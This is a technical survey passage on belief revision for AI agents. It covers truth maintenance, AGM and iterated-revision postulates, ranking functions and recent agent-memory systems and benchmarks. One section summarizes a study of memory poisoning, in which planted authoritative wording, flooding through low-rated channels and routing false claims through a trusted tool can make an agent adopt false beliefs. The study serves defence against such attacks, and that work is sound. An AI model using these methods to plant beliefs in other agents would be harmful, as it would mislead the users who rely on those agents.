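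The rule works in both directions, so u and the rule together imply d, because the room is usable only if the door is unlocked. The agent therefore still believes d after striking out the note, and on better grounds than before. Contracting by d is more drastic. The d-kernels are {d} and {u, rule}, so the agent would also have to give up the colleague's report or the rule. If the rule worked in only one direction, so that an unlocked door and a working projector were sufficient for a usable room but not necessary, {d} would be the only d-kernel, and contraction would remove d and keep u.

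An agent can discard a piece of evidence and still believe the statement it supported. If it finds out that a note it relied on was worthless, it needs to discard the note and then check which beliefs its remaining evidence supports.

### Truth maintenance

Doyle's truth maintenance system does this. It gives every belief the status "in" or "out". "Out" means that the program has no current reason for the belief, which is different from believing it false. Whenever the program draws an inference, it records a justification, a list of the beliefs it used. As Doyle (1977), in *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving*, explains, these records let a program update its beliefs step by step when it retracts a hypothesis, and trace any belief back to the assumptions behind it. The booking agent might have these justifications:

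- d, because of the note
- d, because of u and the rule
- u, because of d, p and the rule
- u, because of the colleague's report

A typical procedure for withdrawing the note goes like this:

1. Mark the note "out", and provisionally everything that rests on it directly or indirectly. Here that means d and u.
2. Look among these for a belief with a justification whose members are all "in". The colleague's report is "in", so u goes back "in".
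3. Repeat until nothing changes. Since u and the rule are now "in", d comes back as well.

If the agent also withdraws the colleague's report, both d and u end up "out". Without the provisional marking, d and u would justify each other and both stay "in" with no outside evidence.

The records also help with contradictions. When the message not-u arrives, the program traces the conflict back to the assumptions responsible and retracts one of them, a method called dependency-directed backtracking. Older programs undid their most recent assumption first, even if it had nothing to do with the conflict. Almeida and Casals see dependency-directed backtracking as a forerunner of kernel contraction. But a truth maintenance system can use only the inferences that somebody recorded. If the second justification on the list were missing, d would stay "out", even though u and the rule imply it.

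Johan de Kleer's assumption-based version of 1986 stores the ultimate support for each belief in advance. Every belief has a label, which lists the minimal sets of assumptions that are enough for it:

| Belief | Label |
|---|---|
| u | {note, projector test, rule}; {colleague's report} |
| d | {note}; {colleague's report, rule} |

To withdraw the note, the program ignores every set that contains it. Both beliefs stay because each still has another set that supports it. If the message not-u arrives, the program records two "nogoods", which are combinations of assumptions that lead to a contradiction. One is the message with the colleague's report, and the other is the message with the note, the projector test and the rule. The program can then explore several consistent combinations side by side without recomputing anything, though the labels can become very long. Almeida and Casals note that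 most systems of this period ran only on small examples. Two exceptions were the DART expert system, which used Doyle's style of truth maintenance, and the diagnostic program GDE, which used de Kleer's version.

### Kumiho

AI agents built on language models often store long-term memories in a database outside the model. In *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents*, Park (2026) describes one such memory system, Kumiho, and claims that it satisfies the basic AGM postulates for revision. Park's company, Kumiho Inc., sells the system as a cloud service.

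Kumiho stores each memory as an item with a series of versions that never change. A tag marks the current version, and the agent's belief base is the content of all tagged versions. To revise a belief, the system writes a new version, links it to the old one and moves the tag. To withdraw a statement, which is called contraction, it removes the tag from every version that contains the statement. Other links record which items depend on which. In Park's example, a client who preferred warm tones now prefers cool ones, and a search along the links finds an earth-tone palette the agent chose because of the old preference. Doyle's program would have withdrawn the palette if it had no other justification, whereas Kumiho lists it for review and lets the agent decide.

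Park claims that the system satisfies five of the revision postulates (success, inclusion, vacuity, consistency and extensionality), as well as Hansson's relevance and core-retainment. Park rejects recovery because adding one statement should not silently revive others, and anyone who wants the old state back can move the tag. It remains open whether the system satisfies superexpansion and subexpansion, the two postulates about conjunctions. Proving that it does would require a single ranking of beliefs, and Park doubts that one criterion would suit every kind of belief. For example, recency seems right for preferences, but the amount of evidence seems better for facts.

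The logic behind these results is very weak, which limits what they guarantee. Every stored belief is a simple fact about an item, such as "color preference: cool tones", and no such fact implies or contradicts any other. Any collection of these facts is therefore consistent, so consistency is trivial. Vacuity requires the agent to keep "warm tones" when it adds "cool tones", because the two do not conflict in this logic, but Kumiho drops the old preference. For the two to conflict, the agent would need a statement that a client has at most one current preference, and Park lists such statements among the things the logic cannot express.

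Contraction has a similar gap. If the booking agent stored d, p and the rule in separate records, contracting by u would remove nothing, because no record contains u. A language model that read all three records could still infer u. Park describes this gap as a deliberate choice to keep the computation manageable.

The proofs of relevance and core-retainment fail when one record holds several facts. Suppose a record contains A and B, and the agent contracts by A. Kumiho withdraws the whole record, including B. Both postulates allow this only if B helps to imply A. Park concedes that it does not, but argues that B was relevant because the agent had stored it with A, which is a different condition from Hansson's. The problem does not arise if every record holds a single fact, which Kumiho supports but does not require by default.

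Kumiho also passed all 49 scenarios in Park's automated test, which covered all seven claimed postulates and included ten quick revisions of the same item and chains of four dependent items. This is good evidence that the code does what Park designed it to do, but it cannot repair the proofs, because Park also wrote the pass criteria.

The guarantees also do not cover what the agent reads. On 5 February, a user of the deployed system gave blue as a favorite color, then corrected it to black on 7 February. A later search for "favorite color" returned both, with blue ranked first (a score of 4.70 against 3.27). Under Park's definitions, an ordinary search should not have returned the untagged version at all. The agent is instructed to prefer the newer memory, so in practice correct revision depends on the language model. Kumiho does well on tests of recall. On LoCoMo-Plus, which tests whether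 a system remembers constraints implied in long conversations, it scored 93.3%, against 45.7% for the best published baseline. The benchmark's developers repeated the test and got a result in the mid-80s. Park acknowledges that a test whose answers depend on correct revision is still missing.

### Governed evolving memory

Orogat and Mansour (2026), in *Is Agent Memory a Database?*, begin with practical failures instead of postulates. In their example, a project's deadline moves from March 15 to April 20, a memory that only adds records keeps both dates, and a search may return the old one. They propose "governed evolving memory", with six conditions:

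1. A query returns the latest value as current, and earlier values only on request.
2. Every change follows the memory's stored policies, and no revision leaves an outdated value that queries return as current.
3. A change to one item triggers a check of the items that depend on it.
4. Revision and forgetting preserve the record of where information came from.
5. Active memory stays within a set limit, and archived material remains recoverable.
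6. Every retrieval makes the retrieved item less likely to be forgotten.

Kumiho's answer about the favorite color would fail the first condition. The third condition is close to truth maintenance. In MemState, the paper's prototype, a new deadline triggers a check of the milestones that depend on it, but not of topics that are merely related. The condition requires only this check, whereas Doyle's procedure also determines which beliefs to keep. None of the six conditions requires the whole memory to be consistent. None corresponds to relevance either, so a revision could meet all six and still mark far more as outdated than the new information warrants.

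The last condition has no counterpart in the AGM postulates. It makes sense for managing limited space, but it also makes a poorly supported claim harder to forget if people keep asking about it. Orogat and Mansour argue that systems built on ordinary database operations cannot meet all six conditions, though they call their arguments "structural claims, not theorems". They present MemState as evidence that such a memory is feasible, but they do not measure whether it makes agents more accurate.

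*MemDerive* (2026), a benchmark for agent memory, also treats the latest version of each fact as correct. Each question has a cutoff time, and a revision or cancellation before that time makes the earlier version obsolete. This is reasonable when every later record corrects an error or reports a real change. If the latest record is a mistake, a memory system that follows this rule replaces a true belief with a false one.

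## Whether new information should win, and whether the world has changed

The success postulate makes an AGM agent accept every new statement. The argument for doing so has two premises:

1. The new statement is an observation.
2. An observation is better evidence than a memory that conflicts with it.

If both hold, the agent should accept the statement and look for the mistake among its old beliefs. This is sensible when the booking agent tries the door and finds it locked.

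With hearsay, the first premise is false. If a colleague writes that the door is locked, the agent has observed only the message. It should accept that the message arrived, but whether it should believe the door is locked depends on how the colleague knows. With a faulty tool, the second premise is false. A lock sensor that always reads "locked" supplies an observation of sorts, but the reading is worse evidence than the agent's memory of walking in an hour ago. With planted text, the first premise is false again, and the author also chose the words in order to be believed.

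An agent can keep the success postulate if it revises its beliefs only by statements like "a colleague says that the door is locked". But it still has to decide whether to believe the colleague.

### Refusing a message, or part of it

Operations that don't automatically favor the new statement are called non-prioritized revision. To compare them, suppose the caretaker phones to say the door is locked and the projector is broken. The caretaker looks after the locks but knows nothing about projectors, and the agent tested the projector a minute ago. The rule is fixed, so the possible worlds are 111, 100, 010 and 000 (door, projector, room), and Dalal's distance ranks them. The report is true only in 000, so an AGM agent concludes that the door and the projector have failed.

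The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes four alternatives, each of which weakens success:

| Operation | What the agent does with s | When it accepts s | After the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-revision | Adds s to its base, then removes entries (possibly s) until the base is consistent | If it values s more than the entries that conflict with it | Keeps d and p, if it values the projector test more than the call |
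| Screened revision | Revises by s without touching a set of core beliefs, or does nothing | If s is consistent with the core beliefs | No change, if p is a core belief |
| Credibility-limited revision | Revises by s, or does nothing | If s is in a set C of credible statements | No change, if C holds only statements true in some world within distance 2 of 111 |
| Selective revision | Revises by f(s), a statement that s implies | If f(s) is s itself; otherwise it accepts only f(s) | Believes 010, if f(s) is "the door is locked" |

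The first three operations discard what the caretaker said about the door, which the agent had good reason to believe. A semi-revising agent could have kept that claim if it had stored the call as two entries. An agent using screened or credibility-limited revision would have believed the caretaker if he had mentioned only the door.

This all-or-nothing treatment also violates subexpansion. Suppose p is a core belief, the agent has no view about the heating, and it hears that the projector is broken and the heating is off. If the agent had heard only the first part, it would have rejected that part and still had no belief that contradicted the second. Subexpansion therefore requires it to believe the second part when it hears both, but a screened agent rejects the whole message.

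An agent's standards may also shift after it refuses a statement. *On Limited Non-Prioritised Belief Revision Operators with Dynamic Scope* (2021) includes a postulate, "change of mind", under which an agent that refuses a statement becomes willing to accept it next time. Someone could therefore plant a belief in such an agent by stating it twice.

### Trust in the source

Selective revision gives the sensible answer about the caretaker, but only because the example supplied the right f. Booth and Hunter (2018), in *Trust as a Precursor to Belief Revision*, derive f from what the agent thinks a source is able to tell apart. The agent sorts the worlds into groups and trusts the source to identify the right group, but not the right world within it. The caretaker's groups are {111, 100}, where the door is unlocked, and {010, 000}, where it is locked. The agent then proceeds as follows:

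1. Find the worlds where the report is true. Here that is 000.
2. Add every other world in the same groups, which gives 010 and 000.
3. Keep the most plausible of these, which is 010.

So the agent believes that the door is locked and the projector works. In Booth and Hunter's own example, a doctor tells a patient that she has a throat infection and that the jewel in her necklace is not a diamond. The patient believes only the diagnosis.

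Here, a condition called proxy success replaces success. It requires that the agent fully accept some consequence of the message, and that it would have reacted the same way if it had heard only that consequence. Booth and Hunter also give a set of postulates that exactly characterizes these operators. One of them requires a finite list of mutually incompatible outcomes from which every possible reaction to the source can be built. For the caretaker, the list is 111 and 010, so the agent's reaction to anything he says must be built from those two outcomes.

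This method handles vague reports badly. If the caretaker says only that the room is unusable, the report is true in 100, 010 and 000. These belong to both groups, so step 2 restores 111 and the agent changes nothing. That is defensible, since the caretaker might be mistaken about the projector, but he might equally have just locked the door.

The groups describe a source's expertise but not its honesty, and Booth and Hunter show that a source can have an incentive to mislead. Suppose the caretaker somehow knows that the projector is broken and wants the agent to stop relying on the room. The agent will ignore him if he tells the truth, but if he lies about the door, it will correctly conclude that the room is unusable. The model also lets an agent treat its own sensor readings as reports from a completely trusted source, so it does not protect against a broken sensor.

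If two trusted sources contradict each other, step 2 can leave no world that fits both. *Belief Revision and Trust* (Hunter, 2014) therefore replaces the groups with distances. The farther apart two worlds are for a given source, the more the agent trusts that source to tell them apart. *A System for Updating Trust and Performing Belief Revision* (Hunter and Tadey, 2023) adjusts this trust according to how accurate the source's past reports were. But an agent often has only its own beliefs to check those reports against. If one of its beliefs is wrong, a source that keeps correcting that belief will look unreliable.

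### Update

An agent that rightly accepts a message can still draw the wrong conclusion if it misjudges whether the world has changed. *A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision* (Bonanno, 2024) gives an example with two rooms, A and B, each with a motion-activated light that stays on until someone switches it off by hand. An agent outside believes that both lights are on or both are off, and then learns that the light in B is on.

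If the agent learns from a photograph that the light in B is on, and nobody has entered either room, it should conclude that the light in A is on too. But if it learns this by watching a robot enter B, it should conclude nothing about A, because the robot would have turned on the light in B whether or not the light in A was on.

Let 11 be the world where both lights are on, 00 the world where both are off, and 01 the world where only B's is on. Revision keeps those of the agent's worlds that fit the new statement, which leaves 11. Update asks what would have happened in each world separately. If the agent was in 11, nothing changed. If it was in 00, the robot turned 00 into 01. The agent is left with 11 and 01. In general, writing K ⋄ s for the update of K by s:

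worlds of K ⋄ s = the s-worlds closest to w, collected over every world w of K

Each world has its own ordering, with that world alone at the top, whereas revision uses a single ordering for the whole belief set. Katsuno and Mendelzon proved that the operators of this form are exactly those that satisfy their update postulates. Closure, success, inclusion, extensionality and superexpansion hold for both operations. The rest differ:

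| Postulate | Revision | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuity | If s does not conflict with K, the agent adds s and gives up nothing | If K already contains s, nothing changes |
| Consistency | The result is consistent if s is | The result is consistent if K and s both are |
| Subexpansion | Holds for every K | Holds if K allows only one world |
| World by world | No counterpart | K ⋄ s contains exactly what the agent would believe whichever world of K it started from |

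The two answers about the lights differ because of vacuity. "The light in B is on" doesn't conflict with "both or neither", so revision has to keep "both or neither", but update doesn't have to. As the consistency row shows, update can't repair a contradiction in K, because an inconsistent K leaves no world to start from.

The subexpansion row assumes that the agent can compare any two worlds. Katsuno and Mendelzon's basic version drops this assumption and replaces subexpansion with two weaker conditions. First, if updating by s makes the agent believe t, and updating by t makes it believe s, the two updates must give the same result. Second, if K allows only one world, everything the agent believes after updating by "s or t" must follow from the combined results of updating by s and by t separately.

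*Relevance in Belief Update* (Aravanis, 2021) shows that these postulates still permit the mistake they were meant to prevent. They require 00 to be the closest world to itself, but they don't determine which world comes next. An operator may rank 11 ahead of 01, and then the light in A comes on when the robot enters B. Aravanis blocks this with a version of Parikh's relevance condition, which allows a change to a world to affect only what the new statement concerns. This version applies to each world separately, so unlike Parikh's original, it also works for beliefs that cannot be split into parts.

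Taken literally, though, the condition also rules out side effects. If the caretaker locks the door in 111, only d changes, and the result is 011, in which the room is locked but still usable. To avoid this, the agent has to add the rule to the new statement or have some other record of causes and effects. Aravanis adjusts the condition to take causes into account and calls the result at least a partial solution.

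In *Propositional belief base update and minimal change*, Herzig and Rifi examined ten update operations from the literature and found that most violate most of the update postulates. They fault the postulates rather than the operations, and defend only one of the violated postulates. They also object to operators that treat "or" as exclusive. Suppose the lights in rooms A and B are off, and a robot then enters one or both, turning on the light in each room it enters. An update that changes as little as possible rules out both lights being on, although the robot may have entered both rooms.

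### When the latest record should win

Many agent memories use the latest record, either by overwriting the old one or by keeping both and choosing by timestamp. This is neither revision nor update in the senses above. *MoM* (2026), which proposes a memory that can leave a conflict unresolved, points out that a system that overwrites records cannot recover from a wrong choice.

Like the scoring rule in MemDerive, this works as long as the newer record is accurate. *TEPA* (2026) reports a test of 300 questions about facts that change, where the latest value is stated outright. Keeping only the last value gave 89.0% accuracy, the same as TEPA's more elaborate method, while keeping every record gave 58.3%.

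Even an accurate new record shouldn't replace an older one if the two are true in different contexts. For example, a client may want coffee at morning meetings and tea in the afternoon. The survey *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) treats such cases as a separate kind of conflict and warns against resolving every conflict in favor of the newest record.

Records can also arrive out of order. Suppose the agent finds the door unlocked on Wednesday, and on Friday a colleague mentions that it was locked on Monday. The colleague's record is newer but describes an earlier state. Katsuno and Mendelzon proposed labelling each statement with the time it describes, so "locked on Monday" and "unlocked on Wednesday" are both true. Learning something about Monday is then a revision, and learning that something has happened since is an update. The labels don't help when two records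 disagree about the same moment. If the evidence doesn't show which is right, *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) suggests keeping both, with their sources.

### What a reliability signal adds

In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, Singh (2026) measured what an agent gains by weighing evidence instead of taking the latest value. Singh's memory system, Nous, stores a probability for each possible value of an attribute, such as a person's employer, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule as reports come in.

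On LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, the weighing made little difference. Singh switched it off for 385 questions, so that the newest value always won. The share of answers that a language model judged correct rose from 69.6% to 72.5%, while a stricter score based on word overlap fell from 36.8 to 36.3. LoCoMo contains few contradictions from unreliable speakers, and Nous gave every report the same reliability anyway.

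When an attribute has two possible values, a report with reliability r multiplies the odds of the reported value by r/(1 − r). A reliability of 0.9 multiplies the odds by 9, 0.5 leaves them unchanged, and 0.2 divides them by 4. If every report gets the same r, a guess changes the odds as much as a careful check does.

Singh then had a language model estimate r from the wording, giving "confirmed" a high value and "if I recall" a low one, and wrote 60 scenarios with contradictory or outdated statements. In four of the five types of scenario, confident statements tended to be true. Nous averaged 100% on these, against 67% for last-write-wins and 90% for a language model that read all the statements in order. In the fifth type, the true statement was hedged and the false one confident, and Nous scored 0%, against 42% for last-write-wins. The experiment shows that a good reliability signal helps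 a lot, but not whether wording provides one in real conversations, because Singh built the link between confidence and truth into the scenarios.

An attacker can fake a high reliability score r by writing in an authoritative tone. Planted statements written this way averaged 0.96. Singh therefore caps r at a rating for the channel a statement came through, however it is worded. In a simulation, four trusted reports established a fact and an attacker sent up to 50 false ones through a channel rated 0.2. The attack never worked against the capped system, but a single false report always defeated last-write-wins, and ten or more defeated a simple majority count.

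The protection holds for channels rated 0.5 or lower. It fails above about 0.55 because, under the odds formula, fifty reports at 0.55 multiply the odds by more than 20,000, while four at 0.9 multiply them by only 6,561. The formula also treats a report from a channel rated below 0.5 as evidence against whatever it asserts, so an attacker could flood that channel with true reports to make the agent doubt them. A safer design would ignore such reports.

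Singh measured two weaknesses in the cap. If the attacker gets the false statement into a tool that the agent trusts, the statement inherits the tool's rating and the attack succeeds every time. Preventing this requires tracing each statement to its original source through every tool that handles it, which Singh leaves to future work. The cap also blocks true corrections. When these arrived through a channel rated 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. Screened revision has the same drawback, since it also blocks true corrections to the beliefs it protects.

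### BeliefMem

*Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is about errors that an agent reinforces by acting on them. If an online service times out a few times and the agent stores "the service has failed", the agent stops calling the service and never finds out that it was only busy. The paper's system, BeliefMem, stores both explanations, each with its own probability, and shows the agent both.

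A new conclusion starts with a probability p between 0.7 and 0.9. Each later observation that supports it with strength Δ raises p to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ), up to a limit of 0.99. For example, if p starts at 0.7, two more observations of strength 0.7 raise it to 0.91 and then 0.973. If an observation supports a competing conclusion, the old conclusion's probability drops to 0.25.

That last step undoes much of the weighing. The old conclusion drops to 0.25 whether one observation or fifty supported it, and a new rival enters at 0.7 or more. So one contrary report, whoever sent it, is enough to put the new conclusion on top, as under last-write-wins. Unlike last-write-wins, BeliefMem keeps the old conclusion visible, so the agent can go back to it. Liao and colleagues also state that the numbers are a language model's confidence scores, not calibrated probabilities.

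BeliefMem still performs well. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the agent completed 59.9% of tasks with BeliefMem, 54.0% with the best rival memory and 22.4% with no memory. On LoCoMo, BeliefMem averaged 42.4 for word overlap, and replacing its probabilities with single conclusions cut this to 22.6. This drop seems to contradict Singh's result on the same benchmark, but the replacement probably removed more than the uncertainty, because Mem0, an existing system that also stores single conclusions, scored 35.2 with the same language model. Singh's comparison changed only the update rule, so it is better evidence of what that rule contributes.

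### STALE

All these methods start from a conflict that the agent has noticed. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice when a later remark makes an old memory out of date without mentioning it. In one example, a user says they cycle to work every day, and months later says they have broken a leg. The second remark doesn't contradict the first, but the agent should stop suggesting the bike for now.

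The benchmark has 400 such scenarios, placed in conversations of up to 150,000 tokens (word fragments). In half of them, both remarks concern the same attribute, such as a home in Seattle and then a new lease in Portland. In the other half, a change in one attribute affects another, as with the leg and the commute. Each scenario has three questions. One asks directly whether the old belief still holds, one assumes it does ("Since the user rides a bike every day..."), and one asks for help with something that depends on it, such as a plan for this week's commute.

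The best existing model in the test, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% right overall. Chao and colleagues also built a prototype memory, CUPMem, which scored 68.0%. The table gives accuracy for scenarios about the same attribute, then for those where one attribute affects another:

| Question | Gemini 3.1 Pro | CUPMem |
|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the old belief still holds | 92%, 69% | 91%, 89% |
| Takes the old belief for granted | 30%, 14% | 78%, 75% |
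| Depends on the new state | 71%, 55% | 32%, 43% |

Stronger models have come out since, so the differences in scores between the questions are more informative than the total scores. Gemini usually answered correctly when asked whether the user had stopped cycling, but accepted the premise of a question that assumed the user still cycled.

Systems often failed even after finding the new information. LightMem, the best existing memory system in the test, retrieved it for 77.5% of the questions that assumed the old belief, and still got 99% of those wrong. The failure began earlier, when the new remark came in. LightMem found the matching old memory 60.5% of the time, but marked only 3.3% of the old memories it found as needing change.

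CUPMem makes this decision when the remark arrives. It looks for old memories that the remark could affect, including ones about other attributes, and marks each as still valid, outdated, replaced or unknown. The "unknown" mark is useful for cases like the broken leg, where the agent learns that the old routine no longer applies but not how the user now gets to work. The method resembles an update with causal links, except that a language model supplies the links. CUPMem runs on GPT-4o-mini, which scored only 8.7% without it.

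Chao and colleagues assume that the new remark is true and that the agent should drop the old belief. In one scenario, a user who lives in Portland mentions finding a bark scorpion in their boot, driven indoors by dry heat, and the agent is supposed to infer that they have moved, though a holiday would explain the scorpion just as well. Because every question in STALE concerns an expired belief, an agent that called all its old memories outdated would do well on the direct questions. *PACMI* (2026) describes a later benchmark of 100 cases that guards against this by including a related, still-valid memory in each case.

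## Revising repeatedly and the effect of order

The AGM postulates put almost no limits on what an agent believes after two messages in a row. If we ignore the room's usability, a world is just a pair of values for d and p. If the booking agent ranks the worlds 11, 10, 01, 00 from most to least plausible, it believes that the door is unlocked and the projector works. When it learns not-d, the postulates require it to put 01, the most plausible world where the door is locked, at the top of its new ranking. They don't constrain the order of the other three worlds, so the agent can rank those in 13 ways, counting ties. If it then learns not-p, it can return to d, keep not-d or be undecided, depending on how it now ranks 10 and 00.

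### Why the current beliefs are not enough

One option is for the agent to compute a new ranking from its new beliefs alone, as Dalal's operator does. An example with two agents tests this option. One believes only that the projector works. The other believes only that the door is unlocked exactly when the projector works, because one timer controls both. A colleague tells both agents that the door is unlocked and the projector works, so they now have the same beliefs. The colleague then writes again to say that the door is locked after all.

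The first agent should still believe that the projector works, since it believed this before the colleague wrote. The second should conclude that the timer has switched the projector off. But any method that uses only current beliefs must give both agents the same result. Dalal's operator moves both from 11 to the nearest world where the door is locked, 01, so the second agent forgets about the timer.

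An agent that revises repeatedly therefore needs a belief state that contains a plausibility ordering as well as the beliefs at the top of it. The ordering records conditional beliefs, meaning what the agent would believe if it learned a given piece of information. Each message has to produce a new ordering, because the agent needs one to revise its beliefs when the next message arrives.

### The Darwiche–Pearl postulates

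In *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, Darwiche and Pearl (1997) proposed four postulates for preserving conditional beliefs. Each postulate is equivalent to a condition on worlds. An s-world is a world where s is true, and an agent rejects s if it believes not-s.

| Postulate | Condition on beliefs | Effect on the ordering when the agent learns s |
|---|---|---|
| DP1 | If t implies s, learning s and then t gives the same beliefs as learning t alone | The s-worlds keep their order among themselves |
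| DP2 | If t implies not-s, learning s and then t gives the same beliefs as learning t alone | The not-s-worlds keep their order among themselves |
| DP3 | If the agent would believe s on learning t, it also believes s after learning s and then t | An s-world that was above a not-s-world stays above it |
| DP4 | If the agent would not reject s on learning t, it does not reject s after learning s and then t | An s-world that was level with or above a not-s-world does not fall below it |

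Learning s can move the s-worlds up as a group relative to the others, but it cannot change the order within either group. In the opening example, DP1 keeps 01 above 00 and DP2 keeps 11 above 10. DP3 and DP4 have no effect there, because both worlds with a locked door started below both worlds with an unlocked one. That leaves five of the 13 rankings, which differ only in the position of 00. The agent can still end up with any of the three views about the door.

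DP2 has the greatest effect of the four postulates and attracts the most criticism. Jin and Thielscher prove that full-meet revision, which discards all old beliefs when new information contradicts them, satisfies the other three. It violates DP2, however. For example, an agent might believe that at least one of the door and the projector works, then learn that the door works, and then learn that it doesn't. If it had received only the second message, it would have concluded that the projector works. After both, a full-meet agent has no view about the projector.

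The timer example relies on DP2, which contradicts R4, the postulate that agents with equivalent beliefs must react in the same way. Michael Freund and Daniel Lehmann pointed out this contradiction in 1994. Weakening R4, which most specialists favor anyway, removes it.

Konieczny and Pino Pérez object to DP2 with an example about an electric circuit. An agent that knows nothing about the circuit learns that its adder and its multiplier both work, and then that the adder does not. DP2 makes the agent also lose its belief that the multiplier works, because the new message contradicts the first one as a whole. Jin and Thielscher reply that DP2 treats each message as a single piece of information. If the agent had learned about the two parts separately, a suitable operator would keep the belief about the multiplier. The reply is reasonable, but it requires someone to split messages correctly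 before the theory applies. *Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery* traces the intuition behind DP2 to the disputed recovery postulate for contraction.

*Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision* proves that the four postulates also conflict with Parikh's relevance condition. An agent therefore cannot have a general guarantee both that messages will not change unrelated beliefs and that its conditional beliefs will survive as Darwiche and Pearl describe.

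### Natural, lexicographic and restrained revision

Three well-known policies satisfy all four postulates:

- **Natural revision**, which Craig Boutilier proposed, moves the most plausible s-worlds to the top and leaves everything else as it was.
- **Lexicographic revision**, from Abhaya Nayak, moves every s-world above every not-s-world and keeps the old order within each group.
- **Restrained revision** moves the most plausible s-worlds to the top and otherwise only breaks ties, putting s-worlds ahead of not-s-worlds that were level with them. Booth and Meyer (2006), in *Admissible and Restrained Revision*, introduced it.

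Natural revision changes the ordering as little as the postulates allow, and lexicographic revision changes it as much as they allow. In the opening example they disagree:

| | Natural | Lexicographic | Restrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 11, 10, 01, 00 | 11, 10, 01, 00 | 11, 10, 01, 00 |
| After not-d | 01, 11, 10, 00 | 01, 00, 11, 10 | 01, 11, 10, 00 |
| After not-p | 10, 01, 11, 00 | 00, 10, 01, 11 | 10, 01, 11, 00 |

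The natural agent ends at 10. It again believes that the door is unlocked, although the only report it received about the door was that it is locked. The lexicographic agent ends at 00 and still believes the report about the door. Restrained revision gives the same result as natural revision here because the ordering has no ties to break.

Konieczny and Pino Pérez showed that an agent can revise lexicographically without storing an ordering. It keeps a list of the messages and compares worlds by the latest message first, then by the one before it, and so on. If every message concerns a single basic statement, the agent believes the latest report about each statement, as under last-write-wins.

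### The independence postulate

Natural revision has a worse problem. In an example from Darwiche and Pearl, an agent sees a strange animal that looks like a bird, and then sees that it is red. When an expert finds that the animal is not a bird, natural revision makes the agent stop believing that it is red, even though its color has nothing to do with whether it is a bird. Hans Rott says that natural revision treats the last message but one "with utter disrespect". Whenever a new message conflicts with the agent's beliefs, the result is the same as if the previous message had never arrived.

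The booking agent can make the same mistake. Suppose it believes d and has no view about the projector, so 11 and 10 share the top rank and 01 and 00 share the one below. It learns p and then not-d:

| | Natural | Lexicographic | Restrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| After p | 11, then 10, then 01 and 00 level | 11, 01, 10, 00 | 11, 10, 01, 00 |
| Most plausible after not-d | 01 and 00 | 01 | 01 |

The agent using natural revision no longer knows whether the projector works, because it learned p without learning that p would still hold if the door were locked.

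Jin and Thielscher, and independently Booth and Meyer, proposed a postulate called Independence that excludes this result. It requires that if the agent would not reject s on learning t alone, it believes s after learning s and then t. In terms of worlds, any s-world that was at least as plausible as a not-s-world must become strictly more plausible than it. Independence implies both DP3 and DP4. Lexicographic and restrained revision satisfy it, but natural revision does not.

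Independence does not rule out the natural agent's return to d in the opening example. An agent with the ordering 11, 10, 01, 00 that learns only not-p moves to 10, where it believes d and so rejects not-d, which means the postulate does not apply. A stronger condition, called recalcitrance, does rule out the return. It requires an agent that learns s and then t to believe s whenever s and t are consistent with each other. Lexicographic revision is the only method that satisfies recalcitrance together with DP1, DP2 and the single-step postulates.

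Jin and Thielscher think recalcitrance is too strong. They discuss a case with the same structure, in which an agent believes that Tweety is a singing bird, learns that Tweety is not a bird, and then learns that Tweety does not sing. If the agent was very sure at the start that Tweety either sings or is a bird, it can reasonably conclude that Tweety is a bird after all. Likewise, the booking agent could be right to believe d again if it had excellent evidence that the door and the projector never fail together.

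### Too much trust in the latest message

Booth and Meyer give a clearer case against lexicographic revision. In a wildlife park, you see a creature that is plainly red, though too far away to identify. A local tells you that if it is red, it is a bird. Then it comes closer and you see that it is not a bird. You should still believe that it is red and give up the local's rule. A lexicographic agent instead ranks the rule above the earlier observation because the rule came later, so it concludes that the creature is not red. Restrained revision keeps the belief that it is red.

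But restrained revision can err in the other direction. Suppose an agent believes that exactly one of John and Mary committed a murder. It gets persuasive evidence against John, and later persuasive evidence against Mary. Under restrained revision, it concludes that Mary did it alone. Darwiche and Pearl think it should suspect both, as it would under lexicographic revision.

The two cases have the same logical form. In each, the agent starts with a belief that is consistent with either message alone but not with both together. Booth and Meyer prove that restrained revision keeps the starting beliefs however many messages arrive, as long as no single message contradicts them. Whether the agent should keep them depends on how firmly it held them, which an ordering does not record because it ranks worlds by plausibility without measuring how much more plausible one is than another.

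### Ranking functions

Wolfgang Spohn's ranking functions, from 1988, add the missing information. A ranking function k gives each world a whole number that measures how implausible it is. The agent believes what is true in all worlds of rank 0. Write k(s) for the lowest rank of any s-world. In Jin and Thielscher's version, when a message s arrives with strength m (a positive whole number), the new ranks are:

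- k(w) − k(s), for each world w where s is true
- k(w) + m, for each world w where s is false

The subtraction brings the most plausible s-worlds down to rank 0, so the agent always accepts the message.

Give 11, 10 and 01 the ranks 0, 1 and 2. If failures of the door and the projector are unrelated, it is natural to add their ranks, which puts 00 at 3. Suppose instead that a technician checks every morning that at least one of the two is in order, and put 00 at 5. The agent now learns not-d:

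| World | Rank before | After not-d, strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 01 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 00 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When not-p arrives next, the agent picks whichever of 10 and 00 has the lower rank. If the door report had strength 1, the agent trusts the technician more and returns to d. At strength 2 it is undecided, and at strength 3 it keeps not-d. If 00 had started at rank 3, the agent would have kept not-d at every strength. So natural and lexicographic revision each give the right answer for some numbers, and their disagreement is largely about evidence that neither takes into account.

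In this version, repeated reports add up. A second report of not-d with strength 1 adds another 1 to the rank of the worlds where the door is unlocked. Spohn's original rule instead sets the firmness of the belief to m, whatever it was before, so an agent that already held not-d with firmness 5 would hold it with firmness 1 after a weak confirmation with m = 1. Adding is the better rule when the sources are independent, but if one colleague forwards another's message, adding counts the same evidence twice.

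### Comparison with Bayesian conditioning

A Bayesian agent starts with a probability for every world instead of a rank. When it learns s, it changes its probability for each statement x to

p′(x) = p(x and s) / p(s)

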